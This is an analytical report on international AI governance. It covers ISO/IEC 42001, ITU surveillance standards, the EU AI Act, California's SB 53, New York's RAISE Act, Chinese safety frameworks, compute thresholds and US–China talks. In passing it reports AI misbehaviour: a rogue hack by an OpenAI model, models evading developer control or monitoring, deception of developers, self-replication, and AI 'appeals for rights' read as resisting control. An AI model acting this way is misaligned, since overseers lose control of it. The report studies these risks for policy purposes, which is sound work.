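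Precise wording is therefore useful only if someone can apply it. If an algorithm has stopped a person's benefits, the convention's modest right to information could help them more than UNESCO's prohibition, provided their country ratifies the convention. Neither text offers a remedy to someone in Xinjiang.

Broad declarations can still help campaigners and opposition politicians, who can quote language their own government has accepted, and they give officials from rival states a reason to keep meeting. But a government can also cite its support for a UN resolution as evidence of responsible conduct, as Xi did in Shanghai when he listed the Chinese-led resolution among China's contributions. The resolution provides no agreed way for critics to test that claim.

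Many states might accept a precise duty to protect children. The Dialogue's co-chairs singled out child protection, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and in June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, called for joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. China's current campaign against AI misuse also covers harm to minors. But governments can interpret "harm to children" for political ends. In 2013 Russia banned "propaganda" about same-sex relationships to minors, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the ban violated freedom of expression. A treaty limited to sexual abuse images could require the same safeguards in Russia and France, whereas one that required AI companies to prevent harm to children would let each government decide what counts as harm.

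## Technical standards written by rival states together

Chinese, American and European engineers already write AI standards together, in far more detail than the treaties and declarations their governments negotiate. They do much of this work in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its parent committee agreed to create it at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, and appointed an American chair, Wael Diab. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027 and an American body, ANSI, as the secretariat.

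### How SC 42 writes a standard

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. The committee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) counts at least 40 countries that take part and vote, 25 observers and more than 800 experts. Each national body works out its position in a committee at home. The American committee includes IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and the National Security Agency, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. China's member is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, but companies such as Huawei also take part. The European Commission, UNESCO and Consumers International can read SC 42's documents and comment on drafts but cannot vote.

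A standard begins as a proposal with an outline and a named editor. It becomes a project if two-thirds of the members that vote approve it and at least five promise experts to work on it. The experts write the text and revise it in response to comments from the national bodies. The finished draft then goes to a wider vote, where it passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. If 40 countries voted, it would take eleven votes against to block a draft, so neither China nor the United States can pass or block one alone. ISO's definition of "consensus" does not require unanimity, only that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue.

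At a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, democracies objected to proposals with editors from other democracies as well as from China. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that Britain and the United States objected to a Chinese editor's proposal for a standard way of describing machine learning models. Seven countries abstained, but the committee still sent the proposal to a ballot. The United States also objected to all three new proposals with Indian editors, and Germany and Britain objected to a South Korean editor's template for documenting ethical effects. The resolutions list the objectors without their reasons, so a vote against a Chinese proposal is weak evidence of a dispute about values.

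The process often takes eighteen months to three years or longer. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) therefore favours using it for management and process standards on well-established problems, rather than for every risk from the most advanced models.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's main process standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security.

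An organisation first has to establish the context in which it works, including the laws that apply to it, what customers and other affected people expect, and local culture and values. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. The organisation sets objectives, identifies the risks to them and decides which to reduce. It must separately assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.

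Next, the organisation chooses controls. An annex lists 38, covering subjects such as the origin and quality of data, testing, event logs, information for users, and suppliers. The organisation doesn't have to use them all, but it must compare its own controls with the list and justify in writing what it leaves out. It then monitors the results, audits itself at planned intervals and corrects failures. If it wants a certificate, an outside auditor checks that it has done all this. ITU notes that SC 42 has also written companion standards on impact assessment and auditor competence.

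These steps don't specify what a chatbot should answer. The table illustrates this with two imaginary companies, one that blocks questions about the 1989 killings in Beijing and one that answers them.

| Step | Company that blocks the questions | Company that answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The law prohibits the subject | The law protects political speech |
| Objective | Refuse at least 95% of prohibited questions | Answer at least 95% of history questions accurately |
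| Main risk | An accurate answer gets the service suspended | An invented answer misleads users |
| Impact assessment | Users lose access to information; managers accept this as legally necessary | Some users may find the accounts distressing; managers accept this |
| Control | Keyword filter and training to refuse | Tests against historical sources |
| Response to a failure | Retrain the model to refuse | Retrain the model on the facts |

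Both companies could be certified. If both chatbots gave the same accurate account of the killings, the first company would have to treat it as a failure and correct it, while the second would count it as a success. An auditor could reject the first company's system if nobody had considered the effect on users, but not if managers had considered it and chosen to censor. The assessment does at least make managers write down what users lose, though they do not have to publish it.

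The standard has support in both democratic and authoritarian states. By July 2025 China's national AI standards committee had adopted the SC 42 standards on AI management systems and on terminology, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025). Britain has published ISO/IEC 42001 as a British Standard. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Alibaba's cloud business is also certified. Alibaba makes Qwen, one of the chatbots that blocked the Tiananmen question when Ablove and colleagues tested it. A certificate covers only the activities named in it, so it may not apply to everything a company sells.

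Commercial interest explains much of this cooperation. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026) reports that members of China's AI standards committee concluded at a recent meeting that standards had become critical for entering foreign markets and complying with rules there. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules add to the incentive by requiring governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A Chinese exporter can benefit from a shared management standard without changing its chatbot's answers at home, which China's own content standard governs.

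### The facial recognition proposal

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes AI standards, but governments make its formal decisions. ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), from a technology policy institute in Washington, explains that companies can pay to take part but cannot cast formal votes, and that the public cannot read the drafts. ITU standards are voluntary, like ISO's, but developing countries adopt them as policy more often than other countries do, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

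The best-known dispute was over a draft on facial recognition in video surveillance from China Telecom, a state-owned company. The ITU registered the project in November 2017, according to its *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The draft attracted wide attention two years later, when the Financial Times reported on leaked documents. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) lists the equipment makers ZTE and Dahua among other Chinese companies seeking ITU approval for surveillance standards.

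The draft listed uses for the technology, from checking in hotel guests to finding suspects. In one example, a system would trace the movements of people who often appeared at certain places in a shopping mall. According to *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), a study from the Geneva-based group DiploFoundation, the systems had to be able to compare one image with another, one image with a library, and every image in one library with every image in another. ITIF quotes a use of the third kind of matching, in which police compare "the country's fugitive library with the local population library". That search would include every resident, whether or not the police suspected them of anything.

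ITIF also reports that the draft required systems to store facial features in a database, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. A requirement like this can build an assumption about surveillance into a product. If a city buying cameras required them to meet the standard, every supplier would have to build a database with a field for race. The city's police could then search by race even if its politicians had never debated the matter. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a supplier would have to assess the effects of recording race but would decide for itself whether to record it.

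Critics, especially from European countries, objected that the draft threatened privacy, made discrimination easier and did not clearly prohibit selling the data. They also argued that a list of police uses was policy, which legislatures should decide, and that a group responsible for multimedia was the wrong place for it. Several governments also objected that the draft was on the ITU's quick route, which suits technical matters. Under the traditional process, the ITU consults governments, and a draft fails if any government's delegation opposes it at the final meeting. The ITU moved the draft to that process in 2020, and in April 2021 members agreed to stop work on it.

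The ITU did approve other surveillance standards. *Geopolitics of digital standards* identified 33 ITU projects from the same period with "surveillance" in their titles, all led by editors from Chinese organisations. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15, stopped two and was still studying 16. One approved text, *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), includes a scenario in which a user submits a picture of a "target person" and searches large amounts of video for similar faces, clothes or bodies. In December 2022 the ITU published *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), which grades cameras by their ability to analyse what they record. A project on recognising vehicles, which shares two editors with the abandoned draft, was still under study in March 2025, according to the ITU's *Requirements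 for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018).

The critics' victory was therefore narrow. Some had suggested that ISO and the IEC were better places for the subject, but those bodies already had their own standard, *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*. It advises users where to place cameras and how to compile a watchlist of faces. Most of it is about making recognition accurate, which helps an oppressive police force as well as an accountable one, even when a more open committee writes the standard.

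### How much influence China has

China's role in international standards bodies has become much larger. In March 2025 it took part in 778 ISO committees, more than any other country, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. It ran the secretariats of 90 committees, compared with 134 for Germany and 92 for the United States. Its role has grown even more at the ITU, where rapporteurs lead work on particular questions. *Geopolitics of digital standards* reports that China had three rapporteurs in the early 2000s and the United States had 60. By 2021 China had 89 and the United States had 16.

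In SC 42 itself, China's position is more modest. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026) counts more than 100 registered Chinese experts, about an eighth of the total the committee reported in 2024. At the Versailles meeting, one of the twelve working group leaders was Chinese, as were two of the 25 project editors the committee reappointed. One of these two editors was responsible for a specification on the controllability of AI systems, which covers how people can take control of an automated system. Western governments want such control too, so Chinese leadership of a project need not conflict with their aims.

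The number of posts a country holds and proposals it submits measures its effort better than its success. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, looked for evidence that Chinese participants had manipulated standard-setting. They read submissions to the American government from 15 private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. Only one described a case of undue influence, and two more said the concern existed. American standards professionals told them much the same in private. Sheehan and Feldgoise concluded that manipulation was rare and largely unsuccessful, but called the finding tentative, partly because companies might have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China.

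The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had been told to vote for a Huawei proposal. Clingendael says that practitioners have seen countries break the rules by aligning their votes, and that China can sometimes persuade others to vote with it. Chinese subsidies for each proposal also encourage companies to submit weak ones. These waste committees' time but rarely change a standard.

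The ITU is more vulnerable because governments control it, but even there Chinese companies failed with their most ambitious proposal, a 2019 redesign of the internet's basic protocol. The ITU's standards also matter less. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that many companies had stopped taking part in its work or following its standards. They may still matter in poorer countries that buy Chinese equipment and adopt ITU standards as policy. China can also turn a domestic standard into an ITU one and then require it at home as "international", which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage.

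China could also block standards it dislikes without getting its own adopted. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found limited evidence of undue Chinese influence but warned that a larger Chinese presence might block efforts to put democratic norms into AI standards. The results so far look better for democracies. In *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, a master's thesis based on public documents, Tripathi (2025) found that democratic coalitions had got language on fundamental rights into most new standards, and that proposals favouring authoritarian practices persisted mainly in surveillance. But wording about rights in a voluntary process standard may change little, as the example of the two imaginary chatbot companies shows.

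### Why the European Union wants its own standards

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a standard formally recognised by the European Commission can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, to write standards for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

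ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit this purpose, mainly because it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which an organisation manages in relation to its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm includes damage to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's software wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than from others, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the bank to record and consider the effect, but allows it to decide that the effect is tolerable. The Act requires the software's supplier to reduce the risk to an acceptable level for the applicants, regardless of the supplier's business interests. The Act also applies to each high-risk system, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management.

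Control over the text is another reason. China and the United States vote in SC 42, but only European national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC. The Commission can refuse to recognise a standard it considers too weak, and its officials have joined the drafting discussions to an unusual degree, especially on fundamental rights.

International standards can still provide some of what is needed. Shared terms and test methods are equally useful in Berlin and Beijing. SC 42 and its European counterpart have a joint project that specifies how an AI system logs events so that someone can later investigate what went wrong. Some international projects also try to address rights directly. Garcon (2022) presented a planned ISO/IEC standard on biometrics as a response to growing concern about privacy and fundamental rights, and intended it as a worldwide reference.

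ITIF would object to the European plan as well as to the Chinese draft on facial recognition. It argues that governments express their values through laws, and that technical standards were never meant to settle every question about human rights. The objection is a strong one, because sitting on a European committee rather than an international one does not make engineers from large companies any better qualified to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. But a law that only requires companies to "reduce the risk" leaves them and inspectors guessing how much reduction is enough, so someone has to specify the details.

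Dividing the work could meet part of this objection. An SC 42 standard could specify how to measure the difference in error rates between ethnic groups, so that Chinese and European testers examining the same lending software would get the same number. European law, or a European standard subject to it, would then set the largest difference allowed for lenders.

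## Rules based on capability in Europe, the United States and China

Supporters of capability-based rules argue that for a few dangers, rival governments could agree on limits as well as on how to measure the dangers. An AI model that teaches an amateur to make a deadly virus threatens the Chinese Communist Party as much as the British Parliament, and so does one that its developer can no longer control. Testers can look for these abilities without asking the model about politics. A rule restricting them could therefore have the same wording everywhere, even if chatbots in only some countries discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

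Since 2024, the European Union, three American states and several Chinese institutions have written laws or frameworks based on capability. The dangers they list overlap a good deal. But the Chinese frameworks are voluntary, and the Western laws identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is becoming a less reliable guide.

### The two halves of the European AI Act

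The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, research briefing last updated in October 2026). A system here is a product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can serve many purposes.

The Act's outright bans express values and apply however powerful the software is. Since February 2025 nobody may sell or use AI in the EU for social scoring, a term that the UNESCO text accepted by China left undefined. The Act defines it as rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits and then treating them worse, in a way that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. This allows a bank to refuse a loan to someone who missed earlier repayments, but stops a city from refusing a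 child a nursery place because the police once fined the parents for jaywalking. Other bans cover AI that manipulates people into serious harm, most software that reads employees' emotions, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models use training compute as a first estimate of capability. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model must tell the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission treats the model as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades it otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering evidence such as its test results and number of business users.

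Companies may sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show how they comply. The code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a recognised European standard would, and the Commission has not yet asked anyone to write such a standard for these models.

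This half of the Act also reflects values. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the code's description of manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes. Neither half applies to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

The EU amended the Act, including its timetable, in 2026, before much of it had taken effect. Parliament approved the changes in mid-June (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council of the EU gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

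| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
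| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The rules on hiring and lending were delayed by 16 months, partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

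The capability duties kept their original dates, but the rules that depend most on judgements about fairness did not. The number of companies affected probably explains this better than the view that capability rules are easier to agree on, though the difference fits that view too. At most a few dozen developers train models above the threshold, while thousands of businesses use software to hire people or approve loans.

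### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a pure capability rule. It covers any developer of a "frontier model", meaning a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

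The law concerns catastrophic risk, which, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, means a single event that would probably kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. A Chinese official could read this definition and have no political objection to it.

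Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report about a frontier model before releasing it, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law avoids a dispute about acceptable risk by letting these companies decide for themselves how much risk is too much. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence, since companies choose and disclose their methods and the state checks their claims.

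The law is so narrow that it has already failed to cover a hack by an OpenAI model (Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026)). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone's life is in danger (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025)), but loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that breaks into a database has shown a dangerous ability even if nobody gets hurt. If developers have to report loss of control only after someone is hurt, regulators will learn about that ability late.

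New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's SB 53 closely but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both with an Illinois law as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California's legislature considered and dropped.

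California may go further. In November 2026 a state report proposed moving responsibility for setting baseline safety standards from companies to the government. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists proposed powers to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap AI that designs its own successors. None of this is law yet. If California adopts these proposals, officials will have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which SB 53 did not require.

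### China's two frameworks

In China, two voluntary documents cover the abilities discussed here. The country's binding rules for chatbots concern content, and its national standard for chatbots omits these abilities.

The first is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the committee that also wrote the content standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, lists bias, misinformation, cybersecurity, easier access to biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control among the subjects of the first version, from September 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, gives more attention to loss of control, recommends that people always keep the final say over AI, and grades risks by where an AI system works, how capable it is and how widely people use it.

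The framework also covers political dangers. Its first version warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare" and to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. The passage on weapons would fit easily into California's law, but the warning about social systems could apply to a foreign chatbot that argues for multi-party elections.

The second document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, looks much more like the safety policies of American AI companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, deception of the developer, self-replication, and AI research that escapes human control. For each danger, a developer sets two limits. A model that crosses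 the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further until the developer has reduced the risk. When the laboratory tested leading models of the time, including American ones, it found none above a red line, but most were above the yellow line for persuasion.

| Rule | Trigger | Main risks | Main duties | Legal force |
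|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | High capability, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add models | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation; harm to rights and society | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Binding; fines |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion damage, from weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control | Publish reports and a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Binding; fines |
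| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027; fines |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China) | No single threshold; graded by setting, capability and scale | Weapons, loss of control, technical flaws, social and political harm | Recommended safeguards | Voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Results of capability tests | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research | Restrict release at the yellow line, stop at the red line | Voluntary |

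All five texts list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This gives some support to the claim that states can name the same dangers, but the lists are not independent, because Chinese and Western researchers read each other's work. The agreement also does not extend to obligations. A Chinese developer that ignored both Chinese frameworks would face no penalty under them, while one that ignored the content rules could not launch its chatbot. The only text in the table that calls for a developer to stop because of a test result is voluntary.

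### Estimating the compute behind DeepSeek-V3

The EU, California and New York all count operations because developers can estimate the figure before training begins. A language model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and about twice as many when the training program works backwards to adjust the parameters. So

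training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The result is about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 operations and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek would have had to train the same model on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and about 450 trillion to reach the American one.

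The number of parameters is easy to get wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, but it uses only a small fraction of them to process each token. An inspector who put the total into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was well above the European threshold.

Chip records offer a second way to check training compute. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives roughly 330 trillion operations per chip per second, about a third of the chip's advertised speed for the usual 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is plausible for a large training run, so the two methods give consistent results. Inspectors could use the second method even if a developer kept the model's design secret, provided they could see how many chips had run and for how long.

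DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 with comparatively little further training. The American government later found an updated R1 easy to jailbreak. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would cover a model of that size, and in Europe the Commission would have to designate it individually.

### Leading models below the American threshold

The same gap now affects leading American models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the statement includes models that set performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid improvement in training methods. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the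 figure includes fine-tuning, so it is comparable with California's.

By contrast, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) had warned that as computing improved, more models might cross the threshold and the law might come to cover too many developers. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill to leave out models below the threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis, although they also stated in the law's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks.

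This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. Kaplan wrote "most", and the forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's largest models may well exceed 10^26. Training one such model makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a record-setting Claude model below the threshold would not need one. A competitor that never trained a model above 10^26 would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were.

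The European threshold is in a better position because it is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. Kaplan's statement does not imply that the new models do. Lower thresholds still become outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and less than 4 × 10^24 after three, close to DeepSeek-V3's figure. Lowering the thresholds every year to keep up would cover many older and weaker models that used their compute less efficiently.

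California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and the law requires it to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. It stopped taking public comments on 1 June, six months before Anthropic released its figures.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an alternative in which companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before fine-tuning, and lower is better. Kaplan welcomed the idea but showed that loss doesn't always track capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model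 practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A limit on loss alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may bring its own risks.

Anthropic would instead combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the company's AI research it carries out. Independent evaluators with access to the laboratories would take part. These tests measure the dangers people worry about more directly. But they have a serious drawback for an agreement between rival states, because the evaluators need access to the company. Foreign inspectors can estimate compute from chips, electricity and time, but they can't test a model unless its owner lets them use it.

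If a dangerous model needs less compute than expected, smaller clusters become dangerous and a secret project is easier to hide. This is why backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal would let developers publish their training methods, assuming that inspectors watch every chip cluster large enough to use them. Nesov was less pessimistic, because the most dangerous abilities may still need more than 10^26 operations. His figures are guesses, and nobody outside the companies has much better ones.

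A law could also base its threshold on a company's total spending instead of the size of single training runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A spending threshold would cover every capable model that such a company makes. It would miss a small laboratory that built a dangerous model cheaply, and a state-owned developer could avoid it by spreading its spending over several organisations.

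### Where the list of dangers depends on values

Deciding which abilities are dangerous requires value judgments, and manipulation is the hardest case. SALAD-Bench, a set of tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it as exploiting someone's trust or pressuring them to act against their wishes, for example to harm themselves. A European regulator could accept that definition. But suppose a chatbot explains the case for democracy so well that many students in Hong Kong decide to protest. A Chinese official could call this manipulation by a foreign power, and an American official could call it a good answer. The two might reverse their judgments if the chatbot persuaded Americans that China's political system was better than their own.

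A single test can also cover both political and technical dangers. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, runs an evaluation platform called Fangsheng. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the platform checks models for gender bias, for violations of "public order and morality" and apparently for "appeals for rights" by the AI itself, which might be an early sign that a model is resisting human control. According to the same study, Chinese institutions may judge public order, morality and misinformation differently from institutions in democracies. A foreign regulator would need the result of each check, because a low overall score could reflect either political violations or signs that the model is resisting human control.

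Governments also disagree about who may use a dangerous ability. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them or a spy exploit them, and each government regards its own spies as legitimate users. Existing laws deal with this by exempting some state activity. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's Act exempts national security. A common rule on cyberattacks would probably do the same, so it would restrict criminals and companies but not the state agencies that the other side fears most.

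Even a biological test requires a choice about how to treat uncertain results. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps of making a weapon, some with a model's help and some without. If 10 of 50 people succeeded with the model and 4 of 50 without it, the model would seem to raise the success rate by 12 percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 25 points. That result would not settle whether to restrict the model. A cautious government would do so, while one that cared more about growth would ask for a larger trial.

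Every capability rule reflects values, but some of those values are much more widely shared than others. Almost every state, including China and the United States, has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons. No government can openly claim a right to make them, so a rule against helping amateurs make them needs no new moral agreement. China and the United States would still have to agree on how much doubt to tolerate, as engineers routinely do for aircraft. They are much further apart on cyberattacks by states, and their disagreement over persuasion is about politics itself. A common rule would therefore have to be shorter than the European code or the Shanghai framework, and would do better to leave out manipulation than to use a word that each side interprets differently.

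### Censorship and surveillance below every threshold

Rules for the most capable models do not address many of the harms that concern people in authoritarian states. The largest version of Llama 2, the model family in the experiment with Chinese state news, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of the European threshold. Facial recognition and keyword filters need far less computation. A government could comply with a strict treaty on frontier models and still block every question about 1989 and track a minority with cameras.

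Supporters can reply that a rule against engineered viruses is worth having even if it does not restrict censorship, just as a nuclear test treaty can be worth having without addressing political prisoners. In the EU's Act, the bans on social scoring and live facial recognition apply even to weak software, while the systemic-risk duties apply to strong models. States that share only the concerns about systemic risk could adopt those duties without the bans.

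The reply is weaker if capability rules help censors. The filters and refusal training that prevent misuse also work on political subjects, so an international standard that required more of both without specifying the subjects would strengthen China's censorship. The standard could reduce this danger by naming the few subjects it covers and requiring developers to publicly list any others they block. China would probably refuse the second condition, so democracies may get only the first.

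### Whether the rules protect whoever leads

Critics also worry that capability rules favour the companies and countries already in front. Anthropic or Google can easily pay for the tests, lawyers and security that the rules require, while a new competitor may struggle to. The American laws partly address this by applying their heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 and treats that clear, narrow scope as a strength, although the institute usually opposes regulation. Newsom vetoed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

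The concern is harder to answer between countries. Duties to test and report do not stop anyone from catching up, but a cap on capability might. If governments agreed today that nobody may build AI that designs its own successors, the countries closest to doing so would keep their lead in everything below the cap. Governments that are behind have seen a similar arrangement in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest to forgo them. China has repeatedly complained that the United States uses security as a pretext for holding it back, and American limits on chip sales make China unlikely to accept a cap on the basis of trust alone.

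The fall in the compute needed to train capable models weakens this objection somewhat. DeepSeek trained V3 with a thirtieth of the operations that trigger SB 53, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were also below that threshold. A follower that adopts efficient methods can make a capable model without reaching the thresholds, so as written they burden the leaders more than their rivals. Replacing them with direct tests of ability would bring such models under the safety rules, but it would also bring back the question of who runs the tests. Poorer countries and Chinese companies would have good reason to object if only American and British institutes could declare a model too dangerous to release.

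## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risk directly since 2024, but they have not agreed on any capability threshold or test. They have agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a series of meetings and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials also describe a pledge at one meeting about military decisions, but the official Chinese reports of that meeting do not mention it.

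### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments first met about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, and the Cyberspace Administration of China and the technology ministries only supported it. The Americans had come mostly to discuss AI, while the Chinese had come mostly to stabilize relations between the two countries.

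MacCarthy and Schonander think this is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade. It may be only part of the reason, since China objects to American chip controls at most opportunities and would probably have done so in Geneva whoever it sent.

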